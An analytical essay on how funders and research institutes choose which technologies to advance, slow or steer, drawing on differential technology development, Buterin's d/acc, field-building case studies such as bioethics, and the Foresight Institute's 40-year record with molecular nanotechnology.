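When staff time is scarcer than money, a funder should rank grants by the good they do per hour of work instead of per dollar. Suppose renewing a large grant does 100 units of good and takes 20 hours, while starting a new organisation does 400 units and takes 200 hours. The renewal does 5 units an hour and the new organisation only 2, so the renewal should come first even if it costs ten times as much. Coefficient Giving's move towards starting organisations makes sense only if its staff think new organisations do exceptional good, or that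 the easy grants need very little of their time.

Its commitments to AI safety nearly tripled in a year when staff cut steps from the process, which suggests that slow procedures were also part of the problem. But the staff also hired people and saw more proposals they liked that year. A funder could learn more by recording why it turned down or delayed each proposal. If it later hired more grantmakers, it could check whether they approved most of the old proposals, which would mean that a shortage of staff had been the obstacle, or still rejected them because of the standard.

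## Deciding whether to advance, slow or steer a technology, and by what means

An institute that has picked a technology can try to advance it, slow it down, or influence what people build first and how they use it. In 2015 Nick Bostrom told a grantmaker's staff that faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, 2015). The Foresight Institute had by then spent almost 30 years trying to speed up that progress. Both thought nanotechnology was important and dangerous, but they disagreed about what to do.

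### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had already recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He presented an early version of this approach at a Foresight gathering in April 2001. He doubted that anyone could stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People could still affect how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes which one comes first. Most later writers call Bostrom's approach differential technology development. In biology, it means speeding up vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying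 biological weapons.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviewed attempts to ban or restrict technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. The bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when a single authority could decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because so few people want it. None of the bans was fully effective. But in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if determined people can get around it. He suggests that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive, without any law against them.

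*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the source. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, does the same job with less risk. Sandberg, a co-author, notes that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings would cut the price by 89%, so early purchases lower the price for later buyers. Few institutes could pay for ten doublings, but they might persuade governments to.

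An early abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised abstract is more modest, calling it "one lens" for finding policies that people should then consider more broadly.

A funder may not need to slow a technology to reduce its risks if few enough people work on making it safe. Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would reduce risk on balance, even if faster AI were harmful in itself. If 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the additions would triple the safety group and enlarge the development group by 1%. The argument is weaker now, because 100 people would add only about 9% to the 1,100 whom McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025.

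Bostrom also warned that funding a protective subfield could lead other funders to move their money to a dangerous one nearby. If a foundation planning to spend $1 million on vaccine research finds that somebody else has paid for it, it may spend the million on gene synthesis instead. The first grant would then have increased funding for gene synthesis rather than for vaccine research.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a wider audience in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name "d/acc". The "acc" is for acceleration, and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants protective technologies that do not give more power to a central authority, a condition Bostrom had not set. Bostrom had listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it would help to enforce regulations, but Buterin fears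 that surveillance combined with AI could keep a dictatorship in power forever. He prefers technologies such as air filters, which protect everybody in a room without anybody giving orders.

Balvi, which grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, already funds such work. Its projects, which must be open source, include air filtering, vaccines and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. But Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, argues that d/acc still needs people to map and vet projects, and money to pay for them. He has an interest in making this argument because he writes for Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for such projects.

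### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

The main objection to differential technology development is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies will protect them. Nielsen has found that well-informed people disagree about many examples, and that each side thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield sounds defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Buterin wants to promote brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with AI but might also let a company or government influence their thoughts. Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall, but even they could help an attacker who had immunised his own side.

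Nielsen's most telling example is a 2002 paper in which Bostrom recommended superintelligence as a protection against other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people today would classify work on superintelligence as protective. In 2002 people worried publicly about nanotechnology more than AI, and now they worry more about AI. He wonders whether the danger that comes most easily to mind determines which technology looks like the remedy.

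Even specialists with good reason to be careful have misjudged how research could be used. Sandberg describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Buterin replies that "defence", like "freedom", is a useful idea even though people argue about borderline cases. That is fair, but superintelligence is hardly a borderline case, since it is the technology that worries many of these funders most. Sandberg gives a better reply, that prediction is sometimes possible and we can say when. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release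 so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

A protective technology is easiest to judge when it acts directly on the harm. A funder can be fairly confident that a better mask will protect people from an airborne virus. The effects of a general-purpose technology such as AI are much harder to predict because many of them are indirect. Differential technology development therefore helps most with choosing among narrow tools and least with deciding whether to speed up AI or nanotechnology as a whole. Nielsen recommends that diverse and independent people evaluate each line of work repeatedly, which would catch at least some mistakes.

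Because one funder is enough to start a project, having more funders raises the chance that one backs a harmful project by mistake, as with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders. It also raises the chance that a good project gets funded. If each of ten funders has a 30% chance of recognising a good project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 97%. Sandberg sees this as a reason to fund protective technologies, which need only one supporter. The risk of mistakes suggests that funders should consult one another before funding anything that could do serious harm.

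Protective technologies also take time to build. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people in AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody can build all these defences in time, so slowing the dangerous technology is also necessary. Buterin had no specific strategy for that in 2023, but in 2025 he proposed making people legally liable for the harm that AI does. Liability would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their computers.

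If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep their own machines running while shutting down everyone else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 funding round for devices attached to AI chips supported similar research. Buterin admits that governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

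### AI before nanotechnology

Some early advocates of AI chose it because they were afraid of nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early manifesto, names nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. It proposed building a "seed AI" first, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. On this view, an institute should ask which technology would make the others safer if it came first, and that may not be the most dangerous one.

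Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the reasoning in more detail:

1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever the order.
2. Superintelligence would speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period after somebody can build self-copying weapons and before anybody has a defence.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
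4. It is therefore better for superintelligence to arrive first.

He allowed one main exception. If the best route to superintelligence was to copy human minds into computers, nanotechnology might be worth having first because it would make the copying much easier.

The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so without a superintelligence to help prevent it, and *m* the chance that it does so with that help. The chances of surviving both technologies are:

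AI first: (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

The factor (1 − *a*) appears in both, so superintelligence should come before nanotechnology whenever *m* is smaller than *n*, however likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

This conclusion depends on *a* being the same whichever technology comes first. If researchers used the extra time to learn how to make AI safe, *a* would be lower when AI came second. Suppose *a* is 50% if AI comes first and 30% if it comes second, *n* is 20%, and a superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology entirely. Then the chance of survival is 50% with AI first and 56% with nanotechnology first. If *n* is 40%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first falls to 42%, and AI should come first.

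The order could affect these numbers in other ways. Bostrom pointed out in 2015 that nanotechnology might produce better computers and so speed up AI, which would leave less time for safety research. Nielsen objects to the second step of the 2002 argument because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case *m* could be larger than *n*.

Those who most feared nanotechnology had a reason to speed up AI. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a successful seed AI, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. AI would have come too late on those dates, so he wanted to build it as soon as possible. He added that he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity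 I'll accept", meaning what kind of superhuman intelligence.

Neither event happened on schedule. If Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology was 50 years away, then by the same reasoning he would have had time to be picky. Ranking technologies by order of arrival requires a forecast for each one and a guess about how each would affect the other, and a mistake in any of these can reverse the answer. MIRI's present call for a halt to AI development implies that it thinks delay would greatly lower *a*.

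### How Foresight chooses

The Foresight Institute has a simpler rule, which is to consider how much attention an important issue already receives and how much its own community could contribute. It considers molecular nanotechnology undervalued and thinks its community is unusually well placed to help, so most of its fellowships, prizes and workshops are still in that field. In biotechnology, neurotechnology and space, it looks for topics that are too unusual, ambitious or interdisciplinary for the mainstream. Its work on AI draws on members who know computer security and cryptography.

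A grantmaker should choose problems differently from a research institute because it can pay people outside its own staff. Suppose an hour of competent work on problem A does twice as much good as an hour on problem B, but an institute's staff are three times as productive on B as on A. The institute should work on B, while a grantmaker should fund someone who is good at A.

But Foresight's rule can also favour whatever the institute already likes. Nanotechnology enthusiasts joined the institute, and their knowledge counts as a reason to keep working on nanotechnology, which attracts more enthusiasts. Considering neglect does not correct for this, because a field that other scientists rightly avoid as hopeless stays neglected and so continues to qualify under the rule.

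The rule also leaves out whether faster progress would be good, which was Bostrom's worry about nanotechnology. Foresight could guard against these problems by asking people outside its community to rank the same topics. It could also decide in advance what evidence would persuade it that a topic was neglected for good reason.

### What each means costs

A small institute can do several useful things for the price of one researcher. In *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018), an appeal to donors, Foresight Institute offered ten public talks for $20,000. It said $30,000 would cover much of the cost of international workshops on AI, and $50,000 would pay for a new group of scientists to compete in its technical workshops. The whole programme came to $190,000. Foresight called the technical workshops incubators because the teams still had to find money to carry out the projects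 they proposed.

Larger funders can pay for the projects themselves. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how philanthropists had built up young fields, mainly to learn what Open Philanthropy could do for AI safety. He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

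One of his successes is law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study laws. Henry Manne, a professor, raised money to teach economics to law professors and federal judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars. Conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, partly for centres at leading law schools.

| Means | Main purpose | Example of cost or result | Main weakness |
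|---|---|---|---|
| Public talks | Interesting people in a subject | $2,000 each (Foresight) | Interest may not lead to research |
| Workshops | Helping specialists meet and plan projects | About $30,000 to $50,000 (Foresight) | The projects still need money |
| Prizes | Drawing attention to a goal | $1,000 to $10,000 for workshop winners (Foresight) | Too small to pay for research |
| Voluntary guidelines | Agreeing on safe practice before there are laws | Mostly staff time | People can ignore them |
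| Fellowships | Bringing new people into a field | 16 of 33 law-and-economics fellows found academic posts (Muehlhauser) | Results take years |
| Research grants and centres | Paying for sustained work | At least $4.45 million over five years for law and economics (Muehlhauser) | Researchers may relabel what they already do |
| New organisations | Doing work that no existing group does | $160 million for Resolution (Coefficient Giving) | A mistake is very expensive |

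The low-cost methods mostly help people find each other, so they are a sensible start when researchers don't yet agree on what the problems are. They are less useful when the problems are clear but nobody has time to work on them.

One danger of research grants is that researchers will relabel their existing work to get them, because academic research readily follows money, perhaps too readily in Sandberg's view. Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that finding researchers who understood the literature on AI safety would be better than having others rebrand their work. He suggested paying capable people to work on the subject for two years without telling them exactly what to do, then judging their progress. This makes sense in a young field where a funder cannot tell which approach is best, but the funder must be good at choosing people.

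A new organisation can be a company rather than a charity. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, runs a programme called "def/acc" that 80,000 Hours promoted alongside an interview with Buterin. A company can grow without further donations if customers want its product, so starting one makes more sense for air filters than for research on how AI might deceive people.

### How $10–20 million changed medical ethics

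Muehlhauser studied bioethics more closely than any other field. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they mostly thought of as competently doing what was best for the patient. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, then raised questions that doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions instead.

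The Rockefeller Foundation paid much of the initial cost of the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The center ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started what soon became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Early members of its staff wrote two of the field's most influential documents. Bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

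In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984 about 84% did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

His impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without this money, but he could not be sure. The histories he read also suggest that the money was unusually well timed. The American Medical Association had largely declined to speak with authority on ethics, leaving room for others to do so. New medical technology raised the same questions in Europe, but medical societies there kept control of the subject and bioethicists had much less influence. An institute that spent the same sum in a field with confident experts might achieve very little.

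Bioethics also illustrates the risk of steering a field in the wrong direction. Muehlhauser takes no position on whether the change was good, and notes that early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new treatments. Buterin thinks bioethics is still too cautious, because it gives more weight to a few deaths in an experiment than to many deaths from delaying a treatment. If he is right, the funders' success in changing medicine made it worse in this respect.

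Muehlhauser warns that he studied the other fields quickly and may have misunderstood them. He also chose cases partly because good histories were available, which probably favours fields that succeeded. He did include two that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Some successes may also be hard to copy. He thinks free-market economics spread largely because its recommendations benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to promote it. AI safety can't count on the same support, since some of its recommendations would cost companies money.

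### When a field can survive on its own

Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to build a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines, AI and atomically precise manufacturing. They wanted to know when a field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and skilled people without depending on a small group of supporters. To reduce cherry-picking, they recorded whether each of the same 29 factors was present in each year of every field's history. These factors included early prototypes, a famous advocate and at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure.

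Eight of the fields became self-sustaining, a median of 18 years after the first deliberate work on the technology. The time ranged from five years for genetic circuits to 63 for meat grown from cells. A field with fewer than 13 of the factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while one with more than 20 had a fairly good chance. In the 20 years before that, the successful fields usually gained tolerant funders, prototypes, practical designs and a network of researchers. Most succeeded without a famous advocate or an idea that easily captured the public's imagination.

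The two fields that had not become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing and a programme of research on reversing ageing. Both had received tolerant funding for at least a decade, so money alone was evidently not enough. They lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became self-sustaining.

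This is weak evidence about what a funder should do. Prototypes may help a field to grow, or their absence may show that the goal is very difficult. Snodin and Kinniment knew of the two unsuccessful fields partly through effective altruists and futurists, who may be especially interested in ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field. The same person recorded the factors and judged when the field became self-sustaining, and so may have been inclined to pick a year when several factors appeared.

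Still, the 18 years are a reason for an institute to doubt that it can build a field in three. An institute also loses much of its influence once a field can find money elsewhere, because researchers no longer need the institute's approval. This is welcome if the field produces vaccines or safer AI, but a funder that is unsure whether a technology should advance has to decide before the field has other funders.

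## What the choice of nanotechnology led to

The founders of the Foresight Institute chose molecular nanotechnology in 1986, so there are now 40 years of results to judge that choice by. They wanted people to build the technology and to build it safely. Nobody has built it, but the institute could still have changed which research governments funded, what rules scientists followed, or whose work got noticed.

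### An institute before a field

Many of Foresight's first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space. They wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology, and they were used to promoting things that nobody had built. In 1991 Foresight used money from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor to create the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology.

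In 1992 Drexler testified about nanotechnology before a subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, a few days before Bill Clinton announced Gore as his running mate. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Gore already seemed to know the subject and called it "a brand new approach to fabrication, to manufacturing".

In 1993 Foresight began awarding the Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 talk about building things at the smallest scale inspired many people in the field. Since 1997 it has given two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment.

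Foresight also offers a Grand Prize of $250,000 to the first people to build both a nanoscale robotic arm capable of precise positioning and a nanoscale device that adds eight-bit numbers. Nobody has claimed it. Such a prize costs the donor almost nothing until somebody wins, and it gives outsiders a fair test of progress. But $250,000 is too little to pay for the work. The programme that Jones suggested to Open Philanthropy would cost $150 million over ten years, which is 600 times as much.

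Another difficulty with prizes is that someone can win one without making the kind of advance it was meant to encourage. In 1959 Feynman offered $1,000 for a tiny electric motor, hoping that somebody would invent a new way of making small things. An engineer won the prize within a year by working patiently with ordinary tools.

### Safety rules for machines nobody had built

Foresight based its main attempt to make nanotechnology safe on a precedent from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, and some feared that an experiment with tumour viruses and a common gut bacterium might create an infectious cancer. Leading scientists asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest work, and most did until 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California to develop detailed guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned the guidelines into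 rules for the research it funded. Many companies that did not have to follow the rules submitted their work for review anyway.

In February 1999 Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing brought 12 people to Monterey, California, for a weekend to draft something similar. One of them was the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, describes the result as consciously modelled on the regulation of biotechnology. By June 2000, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* had reached version 3.7, which asked developers to:

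- build no artificial machine that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment;
- make machines depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside;
- encrypt each machine's blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble it instead of producing a working mutant;
- keep records from which an investigator could trace the copies;
- share the manufacturing technology, where possible, only with people who had agreed to the guidelines, while leaving most of its products unrestricted.

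Insurers could reward compliance with lower premiums. The idea of using insurance came from Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose article in *Wired* that April had alarmed many readers about self-copying technologies. The Monterey group did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave only the remaining 0.01% developing the technology.

Foresight hoped that organisations paying for research on molecular nanotechnology would adopt the guidelines. Jim Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, praised them in a Foresight press release. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) turned them into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. His history of the project mentions workshops, reviewers and congressional testimony, but no organisation that had adopted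 the guidelines. He concedes that talking openly about long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult.

A simpler explanation is that Asilomar dealt with a technology that already existed, as Lewis (2009), a chemist who had worked at Foresight, pointed out. Biologists had stopped experiments and wanted to resume them. Lewis thought self-copying nanotechnology was still decades away, and that none of the work needed over the next ten years depended on having rules about it. Unlike Foresight, which had no such grants, the NIH could also withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its rules.

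The guidelines may also have concentrated on the wrong danger. Lewis quotes the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's complaint that nearly half of them dealt with self-replication, although the drafters thought it unnecessary and unlikely. Reynolds himself wrote that the real problem was abuse rather than accident. A terrorist trying to mass-produce weapons would ignore the scorecard, and most of the technical safeguards would do little to stop a government.

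### How a national programme took the name

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It coordinates research by federal agencies but does not distribute grants itself, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains. The budget request rose from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, according to a congressional committee report. Most of the money went to materials science and nanoscale devices. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that about $1 million a year went to atomically precise manufacturing, assuming that no government was working on it in secret.

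He blamed both scepticism about the technology and the leaders of the nanotechnology industry. He said people at the initiative and at the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, feared that talk of dangerous machines would make politicians cut the whole budget. This is plausible, and Smalley had expressed a similar worry about public support. But Phoenix also said that scientists working on the idea began to find their careers limited in the mid-1990s, before the initiative existed, so its leaders cannot have caused those early limits. Agencies also tend to fund people who can propose an experiment, which few of Drexler's supporters could do.

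In 2003 Congress considered a law to strengthen the programme. Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, told the House Science Committee on 9 April that draft safety rules already existed, and she suggested a study of what nanotechnology could do. On 1 May the committee added two studies to its bill. The table compares the House bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed in December.

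| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing: barriers, likely date and research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Safety of self-copying machines, and their release into nature | Included | Kept |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Included | Dropped |
| Encryption and defensive technologies | Included | Kept |
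| Timing | Within three years for feasibility, six for safety | Both in the first review, due by June 2005 |

Chemists already knew that molecules could assemble themselves, so the question in the new wording was much easier to answer. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which had backed the bill, as saying that neither scientists nor Congress wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". A headline in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* quoted someone calling the deletion "a farce", but Reynolds, by then a Foresight director, considered the law a small victory.

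It is reasonable to give Foresight part of the credit for the safety study. The study kept most of its original subjects, which closely resemble the Foresight guidelines. Encryption, for example, is an odd topic for a nanotechnology safety study, and its inclusion suggests that somebody had read about encrypted blueprints. Peterson was not the only possible influence, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at the same hearing, but the committee acted three weeks after she asked for a study.

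The National Research Council's committee also chose to examine Drexler's proposal, not just self-assembly. Phoenix spoke at a preparatory workshop, where Jacobstein discussed the guidelines. The committee wanted researchers to define some basic experiments and small demonstrations that would be useful in themselves, and to connect with the biochemists already doing related work. This was good advice for an institute too. But in 2015 Open Philanthropy still couldn't find a focused effort to build the technology, so the study seems to have changed little.

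Foresight's success in the House cost Congress little money. The committee accepted requests for studies but rejected an amendment to reserve at least 5% of the programme's money for research on its social and ethical effects. The bill authorised $713 million for 2004, so the amendment would have provided about $36 million in the first year.

Foresight's largest effect may have been to help win money for other people's research, an effect it did not want. Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous and had interested Gore in the subject, and the federal initiative began while Gore was vice-president. The excitement may have helped the initiative get funding, but the initiative did little for the technology Foresight had chosen.

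### Bad relations or a bad bet?

Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people whom doctors can no longer save in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Only about 250 people had undergone it since the 1960s. He thought advocates in both fields had sought public attention before doing much technical work. The attention irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly believed it had brought in a lot of money. Advocates also wrote dismissively about those scientists, the people they most needed to recruit.

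The federal nanotechnology programme largely excluded Drexler, and Regis (2004), in *The incredible shrinking man*, called him an industry outcast. According to a cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue also changed their societies' rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this mattered. He thought doubts about whether the technologies would work might entirely explain the slow growth.

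Other parts of his study support that doubt. Early scholars of law and economics would spend six weeks reading about family law and then publish articles claiming that everyone in the subject was wrong, yet their field spread through American law schools. Bioethicists annoyed doctors but ended up teaching them. Both groups offered something people could use immediately, such as a new argument about bankruptcy or a textbook for a course that medical schools were beginning to require. Nanotechnologists, by contrast, had designs for machines that nobody knew how to start building.

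The claim that popular writing came first also needs qualifying, because Drexler published a paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. Still, one theoretical paper was little preparation for a book with such sweeping claims, and his full technical treatment did not appear until 1992.

Foresight later tried cooperation. Staff from Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratories contributed to its *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007), and Jones, the sceptical physicist, also took part. If hostility had been the main obstacle, this should have helped, but seven years later Phoenix could find only about $1 million a year of spending on the technology. The roadmap is an imperfect test, because it came after the federal programme had settled its priorities and more than 20 years after the book.

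Bad relations are also hard to separate from doubts about feasibility. If young chemists expect working on an idea to end their careers, they will avoid it, and nobody will do the experiments that would show whether it is sound. Hostility could therefore have prolonged the doubt even if it did not cause it. On balance, the lack of anything useful to build in the first few years looks like the more important obstacle. More courtesy would probably have given Drexler a fairer hearing without producing the missing experiments.

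### Two other ways to choose nanotechnology

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which Phoenix co-founded, kept its focus on molecular manufacturing. Its executive director, Mike Treder, criticised the National Science Foundation in *NSF Misses the Point on Nanotechnology* for leaving the subject out of a report. Treder explained elsewhere that, for CRN, responsible nanotechnology meant preventing an arms race, stopping any one country or company from monopolising the technology, sharing its benefits widely and attending to its effects on the environment. These priorities matched the serious dangers better than Foresight's long list of controls on self-copying machines.

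In 2005 CRN assembled a task force of more than 50 people to write policy recommendations (ScienceBlog, *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano's Societal Implications*). Another CRN group wrote stories about how molecular manufacturing might arrive. In *Nano Tomorrows*, Anissimov, Buerger and colleagues recommended looking for responses that would work in several of these futures, because a response that helped in one could be dangerous in another.

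CRN's visible effects were small. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) expanded a paper that Phoenix had presented at the request of the National Academies' committee, so CRN at least reached the people who wrote the official assessment. Phoenix and Drexler also argued in a 2004 article that a factory could multiply its output without free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Jacobstein added a guideline based on that article, but only to another small nonprofit's voluntary rules, and regulators had nothing to regulate.

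CRN's experience also shows that early policy advice can be unreliable. By 2014 Phoenix had reversed his earlier view and thought it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually and in public than for a government to develop it in secret. A funder who had paid to put his earlier advice into practice would have been supporting the plan Phoenix later considered more dangerous.

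The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies used the word "nanotechnology" as the government did, and worked on particles already in sunscreens, coatings and other products. In *Nanotechnology*, a report for the project, Sandler (2009) rejected the common view that it was "too soon to tell" what social and ethical questions the technology raised. Rejecting that view was reasonable for products on sale, which companies could test and regulators could inspect, but it was often too soon to tell what questions a desktop factory would raise.

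The project could therefore check other people's claims, as it did when it audited federal risk research and took the results to Congress in 2008. The House passed the bill under discussion, but the Senate did not. The audit made it harder for agencies to count a magnet laboratory as safety research. It is less clear whether the audit increased spending on real safety research, because toxicologists, companies and the agencies themselves were also asking for more then.

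The project's effect on regulation is just as hard to isolate. By 2009 governments in Europe and the United States were discussing how to regulate nanomaterials, and Lewis pointed his readers to the project for information about them. This suggests that people on both sides of the dispute over Drexler found its work useful, but it does not show that any rule would have been different without the project.

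The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies could do useful work immediately, but a toxic coating is a much smaller danger than an arms race with self-copying factories. CRN concentrated on the larger danger but could do almost nothing about it. An institute choosing between these dangers in 2005 would have had good reason to prefer the smaller one, unless it could wait years for the larger one to become real.

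### What a prize can show

Foresight honoured some scientists long before the Nobel committees did, which is the best evidence of its good judgment. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, shared the Feynman Prize for theory in 2004 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024 for designing proteins by computer. Fraser Stoddart won a Feynman Prize in 2007 and shared the chemistry Nobel in 2016 for his work on molecular machines.

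These were good choices, but Foresight has made many others. Going by its published schedule, it had given about 56 awards by the end of 2023. At most 60 people could have won the chemistry Nobel between 2005 and 2024. If all 60 belonged to a pool of 3,000 leading researchers, and Foresight had picked 60 winners from that pool at random, it would have honoured 1.2 future laureates on average. With a pool of 10,000, the average would be 0.36. The size of the pool is a guess, so this shows only that two laureates is a good but not astonishing record.

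Baker's prize is more impressive than the count suggests because it fits what Foresight believed. In a 1981 paper, Drexler had proposed designing proteins as a route to molecular machines, when nobody could yet do this. In 2003 Baker's group published a protein with a shape not found in nature. Foresight, which had been expecting something of the kind, recognised within a year that this mattered. But protein design is only the beginning of the "soft" route to the factory, and Baker's success does not show whether the later step to hard machines, which Jones doubted, is possible.

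Baker had published the design before he received the Feynman Prize, and he would almost certainly have continued the work without it, so none of this is evidence of the prize's influence. Warren Weaver's grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, paid for research before anyone knew how it would turn out. To show that the prize changed something, Foresight would have to find winners who gained money, students or collaborators because of it. It could compare winners with the finalists who narrowly lost.

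A prize can do some good even if it doesn't change what the winner does. Students can learn from it which problems an institute thinks are important, and the institute gets a reason to meet people who would otherwise ignore it. Foresight needed both after its quarrels with other scientists. But a prize also gains reputation from its winners, so a list of famous winners may mainly show that Foresight benefited from honouring them.

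### The field in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 scientists could design proteins, fold DNA into chosen shapes and place single atoms on a surface. Most of these advances came from biologists, chemists and physicists who were not trying to build Drexler's factory. Nobody has combined these techniques into a general-purpose manufacturing system or won the Grand Prize.

The field's later forecasts put molecular manufacturing further off. In March 2005 CRN suggested that it might be closer than many believed (Treder, 2005, *Molecular Manufacturing*). Four years later Lewis put self-copying systems decades away. The National Research Council instead extrapolated from chipmaking. In 2006 chipmakers could etch features 90 nanometres wide, and if they halved the smallest feature every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. The committee warned that economics and the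 limits of the silicon transistor could easily upset this projection.

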